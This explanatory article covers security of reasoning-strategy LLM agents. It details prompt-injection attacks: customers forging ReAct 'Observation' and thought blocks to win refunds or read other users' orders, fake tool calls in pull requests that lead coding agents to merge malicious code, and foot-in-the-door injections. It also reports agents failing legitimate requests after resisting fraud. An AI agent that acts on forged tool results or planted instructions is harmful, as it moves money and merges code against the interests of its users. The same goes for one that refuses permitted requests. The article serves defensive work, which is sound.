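# Security of reasoning strategies in LLM agents: input checks, output checks and testing for chain-of-thought, ReAct and tree-of-thoughts

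## How reasoning strategies turn text into actions

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. It cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. An agent is a language model inside a larger program that finds requests to use tools in the model's output, carries them out, and returns the results to the model as text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes its output, and puts the results into the next prompt.

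Many agents follow a reasoning strategy, a pattern by which the model writes intermediate steps before it acts or answers. The best known are chain-of-thought, a single sequence of steps; ReAct, a loop of thoughts, tool calls and results; and tree-of-thoughts, a search over many candidate steps. Researchers designed them to get better answers, without attackers in mind. Each one feeds text back into the model, so an attacker who can insert text there may get the model to treat it as an instruction, a tool's result, a score or its own earlier reasoning.

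### The context and the executor

A model's context is everything it reads before writing its next piece of text. In an agent, this includes the developer's system instructions, the user's request, the reasoning so far and whatever the tools have returned. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, which are short chunks of text. Chat software puts markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model gives them weight only because it learned to in training. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that tool outputs typically enter the context with no explicit mark of how much to trust them. In principle, the developer's instructions rank first, followed by those of the business running the agent, then the user's, and finally text from the outside world. But Chu finds that most implementations treat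 outside text as highly trusted.

The executor is an ordinary program that searches the model's output for text formatted as a tool call, runs the call and appends the result to the context. It has no record of why the model wrote the call. A call prompted by text on a web page can be identical to one prompted by the user's request, so the executor runs both.

### One task, three strategies

Suppose a user wants the latest annual report of a water company, with a summary of what it says about leaks.

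Plain chain-of-thought has no tools, so the user has to find the report and paste it in. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a chain of steps and an answer, and the model answered a new question in the same form. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got what was then the best score on a set of school maths problems. For the water report, the model might write that the leak figures are in chapter four, that they fell from the year before and that the company blames old pipes, and then write the summary. Outside text enters only once, when the user pastes the report. What the model writes leads to an action only if another program uses the answer.

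The steps still matter to an attacker because a false step can affect every later step and the answer. The model draws each step zᵢ from a probability distribution p(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁), where x is the input, and draws the answer from p(y | x, z₁ … zₙ). Wei and colleagues tested whether the answer really depends on the chain by having the model write its reasoning after the answer. The model then did only about as well as with ordinary prompting. This result is for arithmetic on old models, but it suggests why an attacker would benefit from planting a step.

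ReAct can also find the information it needs. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a model three actions on Wikipedia: "search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" ended the task with an answer. Between actions the model wrote thoughts, which changed only the context. On the water task, the model writes a thought that it needs the company's website, then a search call. The executor runs the search and appends the result, called an observation, to the context. The model reads it, writes another thought, opens the report, looks up "leakage" and finishes. Model text becomes an action at every call, and outside text enters the context with every observation.

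Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop as a formula:

taᵢ ~ π(taᵢ | q, ta₍<ᵢ₎, o₍<ᵢ₎),  oᵢ = O(taᵢ)

The thought and action at step i (taᵢ) depend on the user's query q and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. The environment O then returns the next observation. So a sentence in the second search result can still affect the seventh action, unless the program has trimmed it from the context.

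Bad observations can cause failures even when no attacker planted them. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failed ReAct runs by hand and found that 23% went wrong because a search returned nothing useful and the model then had trouble recovering. They also presented it as an advantage that a person can correct the agent mid-task by editing its thoughts. An attacker who can write thoughts has the same control, and a user who types lines in the right format can forge observations.

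*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of tree-of-thoughts in which a generator proposes several next steps, an evaluator scores the partial solutions, and a search algorithm keeps the best b and drops the rest. The same language model serves as both generator and evaluator. It can grade each candidate separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a word such as "sure" or "impossible", or it can compare the candidates and vote. On a puzzle that involves making 24 from four given numbers, GPT-4 solved 4% of games with chain-of-thought, 45% with a tree that kept one candidate per level, and 74% with one that kept five.

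For the water report, the generator might propose starting from the company's site, the regulator's site or news coverage. The evaluator grades the three options, and the program turns the grades into numbers and drops the news branch. These scores decide what the agent does next, even though they name no tool. The original system had no tools, so outside text could enter only with the problem. Once a developer adds tools, each branch carries its own tool results, and the evaluator reads those too. Yao and colleagues write that the valuations "do not need to be perfect", which is fair for number puzzles but less reassuring when text on a fetched page can sway the evaluator.

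Newer models do much of this without the prompting. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so they don't need worked examples. The ReAct study had already taken a small step in that direction by training an 8-billion-parameter PaLM on 3,000 successful runs. Using ReAct, that model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version. An agent built on a reasoning model usually still runs in a ReAct-style loop, and tool results still go into the same context. Vendors often keep the model's reasoning in a separate channel from the user's text, which may make thoughts harder to forge. The way the older attacks work probably carries over to these models better than their measured success rates do.

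### Prompt injection, and why escaping does not stop it

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its operators did not intend it to follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They found that text on a web page, invisible to the viewer, could influence the Bing chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar. The attacker here is a third party, and NIST points out that the victim is often the user.

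Programmers faced a similar problem with databases decades ago. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command can make the database run that command. Escaping prevents this by marking each special character so that the database reads it as an ordinary one. Parameterised queries are safer because the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets the text as a command. Both methods rely on the fixed grammar of SQL, the database language, which has only a few known ways to end a piece of data and begin a command.

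Natural language has no grammar that separates data from instructions, so an ordinary sentence can serve as a command and there is no special character to escape. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model does not handle data and instructions separately either; there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can put tags around outside text or train the model to rank some instructions above others. These measures lower the odds of an attack working, but they do not create a boundary that the model cannot cross. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges.

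### Where a program can check the text

Input validation checks the user's message before it enters the context. The program can limit the message's length and format, run a classifier over it, or reject text that imitates the agent's own step labels. Blocking known attack phrases is the weakest form of validation, because an attacker can always rephrase.

Tool results are sanitised after the executor runs a tool and before the model reads them. On the water task, this might mean stripping invisible text from the fetched page or removing sentences that look like instructions. NIST lists such filtering among the defences against indirect injection and says that current defences do not offer full protection. Checking the user's message would not help here, because it was harmless.

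Output sanitisation cleans the model's text before other software receives it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, names the failure to do this as a separate vulnerability, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. If a browser is going to display the summary, the program can escape it as it would an untrusted user's comment, because a browser, unlike a model, follows a fixed grammar. Escaping cannot stop a well-formed tool call that does the wrong thing.

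### Four levels of attacker access

Studies of these attacks differ in what they let the attacker write.

| Access | What the attacker can write | On the water-report task |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The request, or text pasted into it | The attacker is the person asking for the summary |
| Tool result | A page, email or file that the agent fetches | The attacker edits a page that the search returns |
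| Worked examples | The sample runs in the prompt that show the model how to reason | The attacker alters a prompt template that the developer copied |
| Stored plan | The agent's saved list of steps to carry out | The attacker adds a step that sends the report elsewhere |

Anyone can have the access in the table's top row, and anyone who can publish a web page may have the access in the second. The other two rows normally require access to the developer's materials or the agent's storage, so fewer attackers could achieve the success rates reported there. Worked examples can strongly influence a model. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that merely reordering them changed GPT-3's accuracy on one test from 54.3% to 93.4%. The table doesn't cover every kind of attacker. For example, Yang and colleagues studied one who poisons the training data before the agent exists.

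*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) measured how much the attacker's level of access can matter. The agents drafted a plan, reviewed it and revised it, and the program logged their safety warnings without acting on them. Attacks that inserted a step into the plan, and put it back after every revision, succeeded in 4.2% to 72.4% of runs, depending on the wording strategy. An attack through tool output succeeded in 1.8%. Wang attributes this low rate to the planner treating tool results as data. That may be right for this design, but only one tool-output attack was tested and the weakest plan attack did little better, so the experiment does not establish that tool results are safe.

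### What an attack success rate measures

These percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own definition of an attempt and a success. According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

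One published comparison of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals, reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if its best-scoring response passed, while the older method had one try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may come more from how successes were counted than from the method.

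Scoring also adds error, because studies often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the reported rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

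Agent studies have the same problem, and the attacker's access also differs between them. Wang compares a 1.8% success rate for attacks through tool output with 48.3% for plan attacks, but the 48.3% comes from separate runs that also included open-weight models, so the models could account for part of the difference. The 1.8% is two successes in 110 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 4%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons, and NIST calls results in the wider field "routinely incomparable". A 70% success rate for an attacker who can edit the stored plan and a 20% rate for one who can only post a web page do not show which attack is more dangerous. A comparison is much better evidence when both rates come from the same study, with the same models, attacker and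 judge, and only one thing changed between them.

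## A refund assistant deceived by forged steps

A customer who knows what a ReAct agent's steps look like can type forged ones into the chat. In 2023 the security company WithSecure tried this on a chatbot it had built for an imaginary online bookshop, using GPT-4 and LangChain, a popular library for building agents. WithSecure played a dishonest customer and, using only chat messages, got refunds that the shop's policy ruled out.

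### How the assistant normally refuses

The assistant had four tools. One listed the orders for a given user ID, one returned the current date, one returned the refund policy, and one paid a refund. The policy allowed a refund only if the customer had placed the order more than two weeks earlier and its status was "not shipped". The system instructions gave the customer's name and ID and required the assistant to work only with that ID, stay within the policy, get the date from the tool and never from the user, and check the date, policy and order before every refund.

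WithSecure first asked for a refund on *The Great Gatsby* without any tricks. The model wrote a call to list the orders of user 15, and the executor returned two. *Gatsby* cost $6.99, was ordered on 27 September 2023 and had not shipped. *To Kill a Mockingbird* cost $7.99 and had arrived. The model then wrote calls to get the policy and the current date, which was 4 October. The order was only seven days old, so the model refused the refund. It also refused to accept a different date from the customer.

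In LangChain's version of ReAct, the model wrote each tool call as a short block of structured text under the label "Thought", and the executor added the result under "Observation". Both labels were ordinary words that anyone could type.

### Forged results

The customer asked for the *Gatsby* refund again. This time the message also imitated the agent's date check, including a call to the date tool and a result of 30 November. The model treated the check as one it had already made and skipped the real one. By that date the order would have been nine weeks old, which made it eligible for a refund. The attack combines a forged observation with thought injection, which is planted text that the model takes for its own earlier reasoning.

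The executor never ran the forged call, because it looks for calls only in the model's output. The model also reasoned soundly from the date it had.

*To Kill a Mockingbird* had already arrived, so the customer had to fake more than the date. They forged the result of the order lookup, changing the status to "not shipped", the order date to 27 August and the price to $7,000.99. The model skipped the real lookup and refunded the forged price. WithSecure points out that such an attack needs no jailbreak, because the customer never asks the model to break a rule.

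### Calls that the model repeats

The other kind of attack makes the model write a real call. The customer asked the model to repeat some text, which was a refund call for $10,000.99. The executor cannot distinguish a call the model is quoting from one it has decided to make, so it runs the call.

WithSecure then tried to read another customer's orders. GPT-4 followed its rule about user IDs when it refused a plain request and when it refused to repeat a call that contained a different user ID. It complied when WithSecure described the user ID as an order ID and asked the model to fill it into a template.

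### Why written rules were not enough

The instructions told the model to check the date with the tool, and according to its context it had done so. Such a rule depends on the model distinguishing real steps from forged ones, but its only record of the steps was the context, which the customer had partly written. Adding a rule against forged results would have the same weakness, because the model would still have to detect the forgery.

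A request to repeat a forbidden call conflicts with the rules, so better training should make the model refuse more often. But the customer can keep rewording the request, and the model only has to comply once for a payment to go out.

WithSecure showed single examples on a model that is now old and reported no success rates. Later studies measured how well agents follow a written policy when customers try to manipulate them. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion planned around the policy worked better than conventional jailbreaks, and that simple defences gave only some protection. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the agents a policy that explicitly banned everything the simulated customers were after, and hid it from the customers. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed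 in 28% to 48% of cases. In some of these failures, the agent resisted the fraud but then did not complete a legitimate request that followed.

In a harder version of the test, the customer first completed an unrelated, honest task. Sending the full policy again just before the attack made almost no difference. Across two models, the failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it. These customers used stories and pressure rather than forged steps, so the figures do not show how often WithSecure's attacks would work today. They do suggest that restating a rule is much less effective than enforcing it.

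### Repairing the bookshop

WithSecure advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools. The bookshop's refund tool would be unsafe in that case, because the caller chooses the amount.

| Attack | User ID from the login session | Checks inside the refund tool | Protected channel for tool results |
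|---|---|---|---|
| Forged date | No effect | Stops the payment | Makes it harder |
| Forged order record | No effect | Stops the payment | Makes it harder |
| Repeated refund call | No effect | Stops the payment | No effect |
| Reading another customer's orders | Stops it | No effect | No effect |

**The program can fill in the user ID from the login session.** The order tool then does not need one from the model. Alternatively, the tool can accept an ID from the model and reject any that does not match the session, but removing the ID parameter leaves less to go wrong.

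The ID should not pass through the model on its way to the tool, even if it comes from a reliable source. In a practice chatbot that WithSecure released in December 2023, catalogued in Ecosyste.ms' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent*, one tool looks up the current user and returns the ID to the model, which copies it into the next tool call. A customer can forge the lookup's result and make the agent fetch someone else's transactions.

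**The refund tool should recompute eligibility and the amount itself.** The model should supply only an order number. The tool then finds the order in the shop's database, confirms that it belongs to the logged-in customer, reads its status and date, compares the date with the server's clock and pays the recorded price. For *Gatsby*, it would find that the order is seven days old and refuse the refund. The model might still use the false date and promise the customer a refund, but the tool would not pay it. Refused calls are also worth investigating because, as David C notes, failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

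Rules in code can also help with honest customers. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated an airline's and a retailer's rules, including some on refunds, into a program that checked each action before it ran, blocked those that broke the rules and told the agent why. On tasks where the program blocked something, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher for the airline and 8 points higher for the retailer than when the same models did those tasks without it. The median check took less than a millisecond. The simulated customers were not attackers, so these results are evidence that such checks are practical but don't show how much fraud they stop.

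Code can only check facts it can access. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues added fixed checks on tool calls, the average failure rate fell from 39% to 31%. The checks used the call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results, so they could miss violations apparent only from the conversation. A bookshop that gave refunds for damaged books would have a similar problem, because its database would not show whether a cover had arrived torn.

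**One defense is to keep tool results in a channel that users cannot write to.** WithSecure recommended ChatML, an early OpenAI format that separated the user's messages from other content, but warned that it was imperfect. Its successors are now common.

### What structured tool calling changes

With structured tool calling, the program gives the model a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "tool". The model returns its calls in a separate field, and the executor reads only that field. If the model repeats the text of a refund call in its reply, the executor doesn't run it. The customer could still persuade the model to make a real call, so the checks inside the tool remain necessary.

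Only the software can insert the special tokens that separate messages. If a customer types the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens. The customer therefore cannot create a genuine tool result, but the model may still mistake an imitation for one.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models identify the author of a message partly from its wording and apparent formatting, even though the real markers would be enough. The paper tested the reverse of the refund attack, using tool results that posed as user messages. The agents did everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars, and the planted requests came from the same pool of tasks as the real ones, so a model had little reason to refuse them as harmful. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro,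 where the rate was 72.5%. These rates may not carry over to customers who forge tool results, but the same confusion could help them. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, lists counterfeit tool results as a separate type, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) covers a related attack that imitates a model's reasoning style.

### Agent data injection

The bookshop's attacker was the customer, but WithSecure warned that a book review could also carry planted text if the assistant fetched reviews. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks of this sort, in which a third party plants false facts rather than instructions. They divide what the model reads into instructions (I), trusted data (T) and untrusted data (U). The sender field of an email is trusted, because the email service fills it in,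 and so is the record of which tools have run. The body of the email is untrusted. If an attacker adds text A to the untrusted data, the two kinds of attack have these effects:

Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

In instruction injection, the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In agent data injection, it responds as if the text came from a trusted tool and continues the user's task using false information.

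One of their attacks closely resembles the forged order lookup. A developer asks a coding agent to review a pull request (a proposed change to a program) and merge it if it looks good. The attacker's description of the change contains a fake tool call that appears to fetch the code, followed by a harmless-looking result. The agent reads the description, treats the code review as done and merges the real change, which is malicious. This worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three asked the user to approve the merge, but the reasoning they displayed was based on the forged code. The three companies have acknowledged the reports.

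The attacker has to know only roughly what format the agent uses. Many tools return data as JSON, which separates fields with quotation marks and braces. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took forged fields as real in 41.8% of tests even when the tool escaped the quotation marks in the attacker's text, and in 38.8% when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks. Stripping all such characters nearly eliminated the attack on JSON data, but damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and lowered accuracy on harmless tasks from 81–85% to 68–72%.

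They then compared both kinds of attack on a ReAct agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, Slack and travel tasks. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and data injection in 49.1%. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap does not precisely measure relative danger, but it shows that an agent can resist planted instructions and still be deceived by planted facts.

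Defences designed to stop injected instructions blocked few of the 108 data attacks. A filter that looked for such instructions caught none, and a second model, which judged whether each action fitted the user's request, allowed 94, probably because most of the actions did fit. Adding a random suffix to field names, which attackers could not predict, lowered the attacks' success rate to 28.7% with little loss of usefulness. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a total. Only strict tracking of where data came from and what it influenced stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

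The bookshop's refund tool can avoid much of this burden because the shop has its own record of every order. A merge tool has no equivalent record of whether code is safe, but the program can keep a log of the calls it actually ran. Palumbo and colleagues used such a log to block a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor from uploading code until security scans had covered every recent edit. A forged scan result in the context would not satisfy that check, because the log would contain no matching call.

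## Early commitment in ReAct agents and which tool results to check

A log of real calls exposes a forged tool result, but it does not help when a real tool returns a real page that contains an attacker's request. Whether a ReAct agent carries out that request depends partly on what else the page asks for and partly on how far into the task the agent is when it reads the page. Both factors matter to developers because every check on a tool result takes time and money, and they want to know which results they can leave unchecked.

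### A harmless request before the harmful one

In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that puts a trivial request, such as a sum, and a harmful one in the same tool result. In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a website. The agent reads a public bug report, which asks it to do a small calculation and then send the administrator's credentials to the attacker. The researchers call this a foot-in-the-door attack, after a 1966 psychology study in which people who had agreed to a small request became more likely to agree to a larger one.

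The researchers took 510 cases from InjecAgent, a public set of tests for indirect prompt injection. Each case tries to make the agent take a single directly harmful action. They ran the cases on four models and used GPT-4o-mini to generate realistic tool results. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's parameters. They excluded invalid runs, in which the agent's output did not fit the ReAct format or named a tool that did not exist.

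| Model | Harmful request alone | With a harmless request added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 54.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 91.6% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 76.4% |

The right-hand column averages over eight harmless tools, including a calculator, a timer and a weather forecast.

Excluding invalid runs could have distorted the comparison. On average, 28% of runs were invalid with the harmful request alone and 10% with both requests. The paper calls the conditions comparable, but for Llama 3.1 the shares were 49% and 11%. If every invalid run counts as a failed attack, the effect is larger, with success rates of roughly 27% for the harmful request alone and 69% for both requests. If invalid runs instead count as successes for the harmful request alone and as failures for both requests, the rates are about 55% and 69%. Even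 under this least favorable assumption, the success rate is higher with both requests for every model except Llama 3.1.

The evidence is weaker for harmless requests that name a tool the agent does not have. The paper highlights the calculator, which raised the mean attack success rate to 56.9%. Across all eight tools the mean was 47.0%, only five points above the harmful request alone, and both Llama models resisted slightly more often. The count also excludes, as invalid, runs in which the agent tried to call the missing tool.

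The researchers then varied the order of the two requests. Success was 13.1 points higher when the harmless request came earlier in the text than when it came later, and 4.6 points higher when the agent was to act on it earlier. Every arrangement, including those that put the harmless request last, succeeded more often than the harmful request alone, so a small commitment leading to a larger one cannot fully explain the effect. The harmless request may also make the whole passage look more like part of the agent's task. Putting it first also moves the harmful request towards the end of the tool result, where Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolHazard* that injected text works better.

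### Does the thought decide the action?

Nakash and colleagues tested where the agent commits itself by writing its first thought after the tool result. When that thought accepted the harmful request, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.3% to 95.4%, and the mean across models rose from 41.9% to 87.8%. When the tool result contained both a harmless calculation and the harmful request, a thought that mentioned only the calculation raised the mean from 81.8% to 93.0%. An attacker who can only edit a web page cannot write the agent's thoughts directly, so these figures describe the models' behaviour rather than the risk from such an attacker. They also don't show how 2026 models treat planted thoughts.

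Nakash and colleagues conclude that a ReAct agent judges safety mostly while it writes the thought and rarely judges it again. In some runs, they found that the agent remarked that a request looked odd and then carried it out. They suggest this happens because training on ReAct transcripts may teach a model that an action follows every thought.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent's actions follow its stated intentions, but weaker evidence that the model assesses safety in the thought. The researchers supplied a thought that already contained the decision, and a language model tends to continue text consistently whether or not it assesses the risk.

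*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) found that the content of ReAct's thoughts matters surprisingly little. The researchers rewrote the thoughts in the prompt's worked examples and measured how often the agent finished its task in AlfWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. In a placebo version, they replaced the useful thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task.

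| Model | Original thoughts | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 30.0% |

Only Claude 3 Opus got much worse. Similarity between the examples and the task mattered far more. When both examples showed a different kind of household task, no model succeeded more than 6.6% of the time. Verma and colleagues also found that 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's thoughts led straight to an action the game did not allow.

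These results can both be right, because Verma and colleagues changed the thoughts in the examples and measured planning over a whole task, while Nakash and colleagues changed the agent's current thought and measured whether one particular call followed. A thought may do little to help an agent find a spray bottle and still make the call it names much more likely. The AlfWorld result comes from one game and old models, with only 60 tasks each for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but it is a reason to doubt that thoughts fully record why an agent acts. A defence that reads only the thoughts would miss any reasons they leave out.

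### Three checks on the thought

Nakash and colleagues built three defences that check the agent's thought before the action runs. Self-reflection, which needs the least compute, adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to evaluate the safety of each thought. The hesitation check uses a separate model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge whether the thought shows any reluctance. The safety check is broader and assesses whether it is safe and appropriate to proceed. To measure false alarms, the researchers had GPT-4o generate 1,000 harmless thoughts.

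| Defence | Mean success, harmful request alone | Mean success, calculation added | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 82% | – |
| Self-reflection | 38% | 80% | 0% |
| Hesitation check | 34% | 70% | 0% |
| Safety check | 4% | 7% | 16% |

Self-reflection barely helped, and with Mixtral it made the foot-in-the-door attack slightly more successful. The hesitation check can stop an attack only when the agent's thoughts express doubt. It lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 65.5% to 62.0%, so most of that model's harmful thoughts must have sounded confident.

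The safety check is the only one of the three that stopped most attacks, but it has a 16% false-alarm rate. If it examines five thoughts per task and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 58% of harmless tasks at least once (1 − 0.84⁵). Nakash and colleagues warn that people who see so many alerts may stop reading them carefully. The true false-alarm rate could be higher or lower, because the invented thoughts used to measure it mostly describe a user's request and a suitable tool, while the check is meant for thoughts that follow a tool result.

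The attacks in these tests asked for actions clearly unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a security setting during a product lookup. That makes a thought easy to flag. Nobody rewrote the attacks to get past the safety check, so its 7% is probably a best case.

### Erasing the reasoning that followed an injection

If thoughts steer later actions, removing an attacker's text from a tool result may come too late, because the agent has already written thoughts that accept the text, and those thoughts stay in the context. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore cleans the tool result and also erases what the agent wrote after reading it.

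Their defence starts when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending money or writing a file. It measures how much each part of the context contributed to that proposal. For a proposed action Y, a context C and a part X, the influence of X is

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

where |Y| is the action's length in tokens. If the action becomes much less likely once a tool result is gone, that result had a strong influence. The program flags a tool result S when Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ, where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the developer sets. With the default τ = 0, it flags any result that influenced the action more than the user did. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, does the calculation, because commercial services often do not reveal the probabilities.

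Another model then removes instructions from the flagged results. The program replaces every thought written after the first flagged result with a short redaction notice, and the agent chooses its action again.

One of the paper's examples shows why erasing the agent's earlier thought matters. A user asks a banking agent to act on a landlord's notice of a rent increase. Planted text in the notice claims that the agent must make a payment to see the full document. The program removes this text, but the agent still sends the money because its earlier thought describes the payment as necessary. When the thought is erased too, the agent returns to the rent increase.

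Averaged over several models and attacks, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time with cleaning alone and 0.29% with both cleaning and erasing. The share of harmless tasks completed rose slightly, from 74.6% to 75.1%. Without any defence, the average success rate across the nine combinations of model and attack that the paper lists is about 11%, so cleaning prevents most of the successful attacks and erasing prevents most of the rest.

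Checking tool results only before a privileged action also saves time. Kim and colleagues compared their method, CausalArmor, with PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result. On harmless tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, an undefended agent completed 92.8% of tasks. CausalArmor completed 86.6% and took 1.22 times as long as the undefended agent, while PromptArmor completed 77.3% and took 1.78 times as long. Both defences kept the attack success rate below 0.5%.

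Erasing thoughts does not reverse calls the agent has already made. In the banking example, the agent had also looked up recent transactions for the attacker's purposes, and that list stayed in the context. Redaction also removes sound reasoning, and it makes incidents harder to investigate unless the program keeps a separate log. An attacker might also spread a request over several tool results so that no single result influences the agent's action more than the user's request does. Kim and colleagues think this is hard to do in ordinary language, because some sentence usually has to trigger the action, but they acknowledge that their test offers no guarantee against it.

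### How far into the task the agent reads the text

CausalArmor chooses what to clean based on its influence. A simpler rule, based on position, would clean only the first tool result. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) recommends cleaning at least the first result, based on a small experiment from May 2026.

Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios covering calendars, email, files, permissions and deletion, each with a user's goal and an expected sequence of three tools. In each run, one tool's result ended with an urgent-sounding instruction, and the attack counted as successful if the attacker's email address, file path or other target appeared in an action the agent took. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the instruction was in the first tool's result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third.

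Many of these runs ended before the agent reached the planted text. For example, an agent asked about this week's meetings looks at the calendar and answers, and never opens the contact list where the instruction is waiting. The success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(agent reaches the text) × P(agent follows it | agent reaches it)

Rashidi's counts allow both parts to be worked out.

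| Position of the planted text | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that followed it | Success in all runs | Success in runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second tool | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third tool | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth tool | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth tool | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

From the first tool to the second, the success rate falls by two thirds across all runs, but only from 67% to 57% among runs in which the agent reached the instruction. The agent never reached the instruction in 13 of the 16 failures at the second tool and 13 of the 18 at the third. No scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool, so only agents that made extra calls could read anything there.

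Rashidi suggests that agents also resist later text better, because earlier harmless results have established what the task is about. The fall from 12 of 18 to 2 of 7 fits that idea, but chance could easily account for it (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.18). One of the two successes at the third tool came from an agent that called that tool early, so it did not read the text third.

The study also used the number of tool calls to infer whether an agent had reached the instruction. This could misclassify runs because a bug left the instruction undelivered in five combinations of scenario and position. If any of those runs were counted as reaching the instruction, the true rate of following it would be higher than the table suggests. All 460 runs in the paper cost about 36 cents in total, so a much larger repeat would be affordable.

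Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the instruction at any position. When the text was in the first tool's result, Haiku made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 runs, so those runs cannot show whether it would resist planted text. It called at least one tool in the other 11. None of those 11 runs ended in a successful attack, but the 95% confidence interval still allows a success rate of up to 26%. The zero success rates at later positions are weaker evidence, because Haiku rarely made more than one call and so rarely reached the text.

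Rashidi also tested whether limiting the number of turns, which developers often do to control costs, changes the risk. The paper gives conflicting results for a three-turn limit. A figure summarising the study's design shows 10% success and describes the limit as blocking the attack, but the results table shows 60% when the text is in the first tool's result, the same as under a five-turn limit. The body of the paper and its detailed counts match the table, so the 10% is probably an error.

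### Why cleaning the first result is not enough

Rashidi argues for concentrating on the first tool result because it accounted for 12 of the 18 successes, or 67%. Unlike checking every result, checking one doesn't take more work as the number of calls grows.

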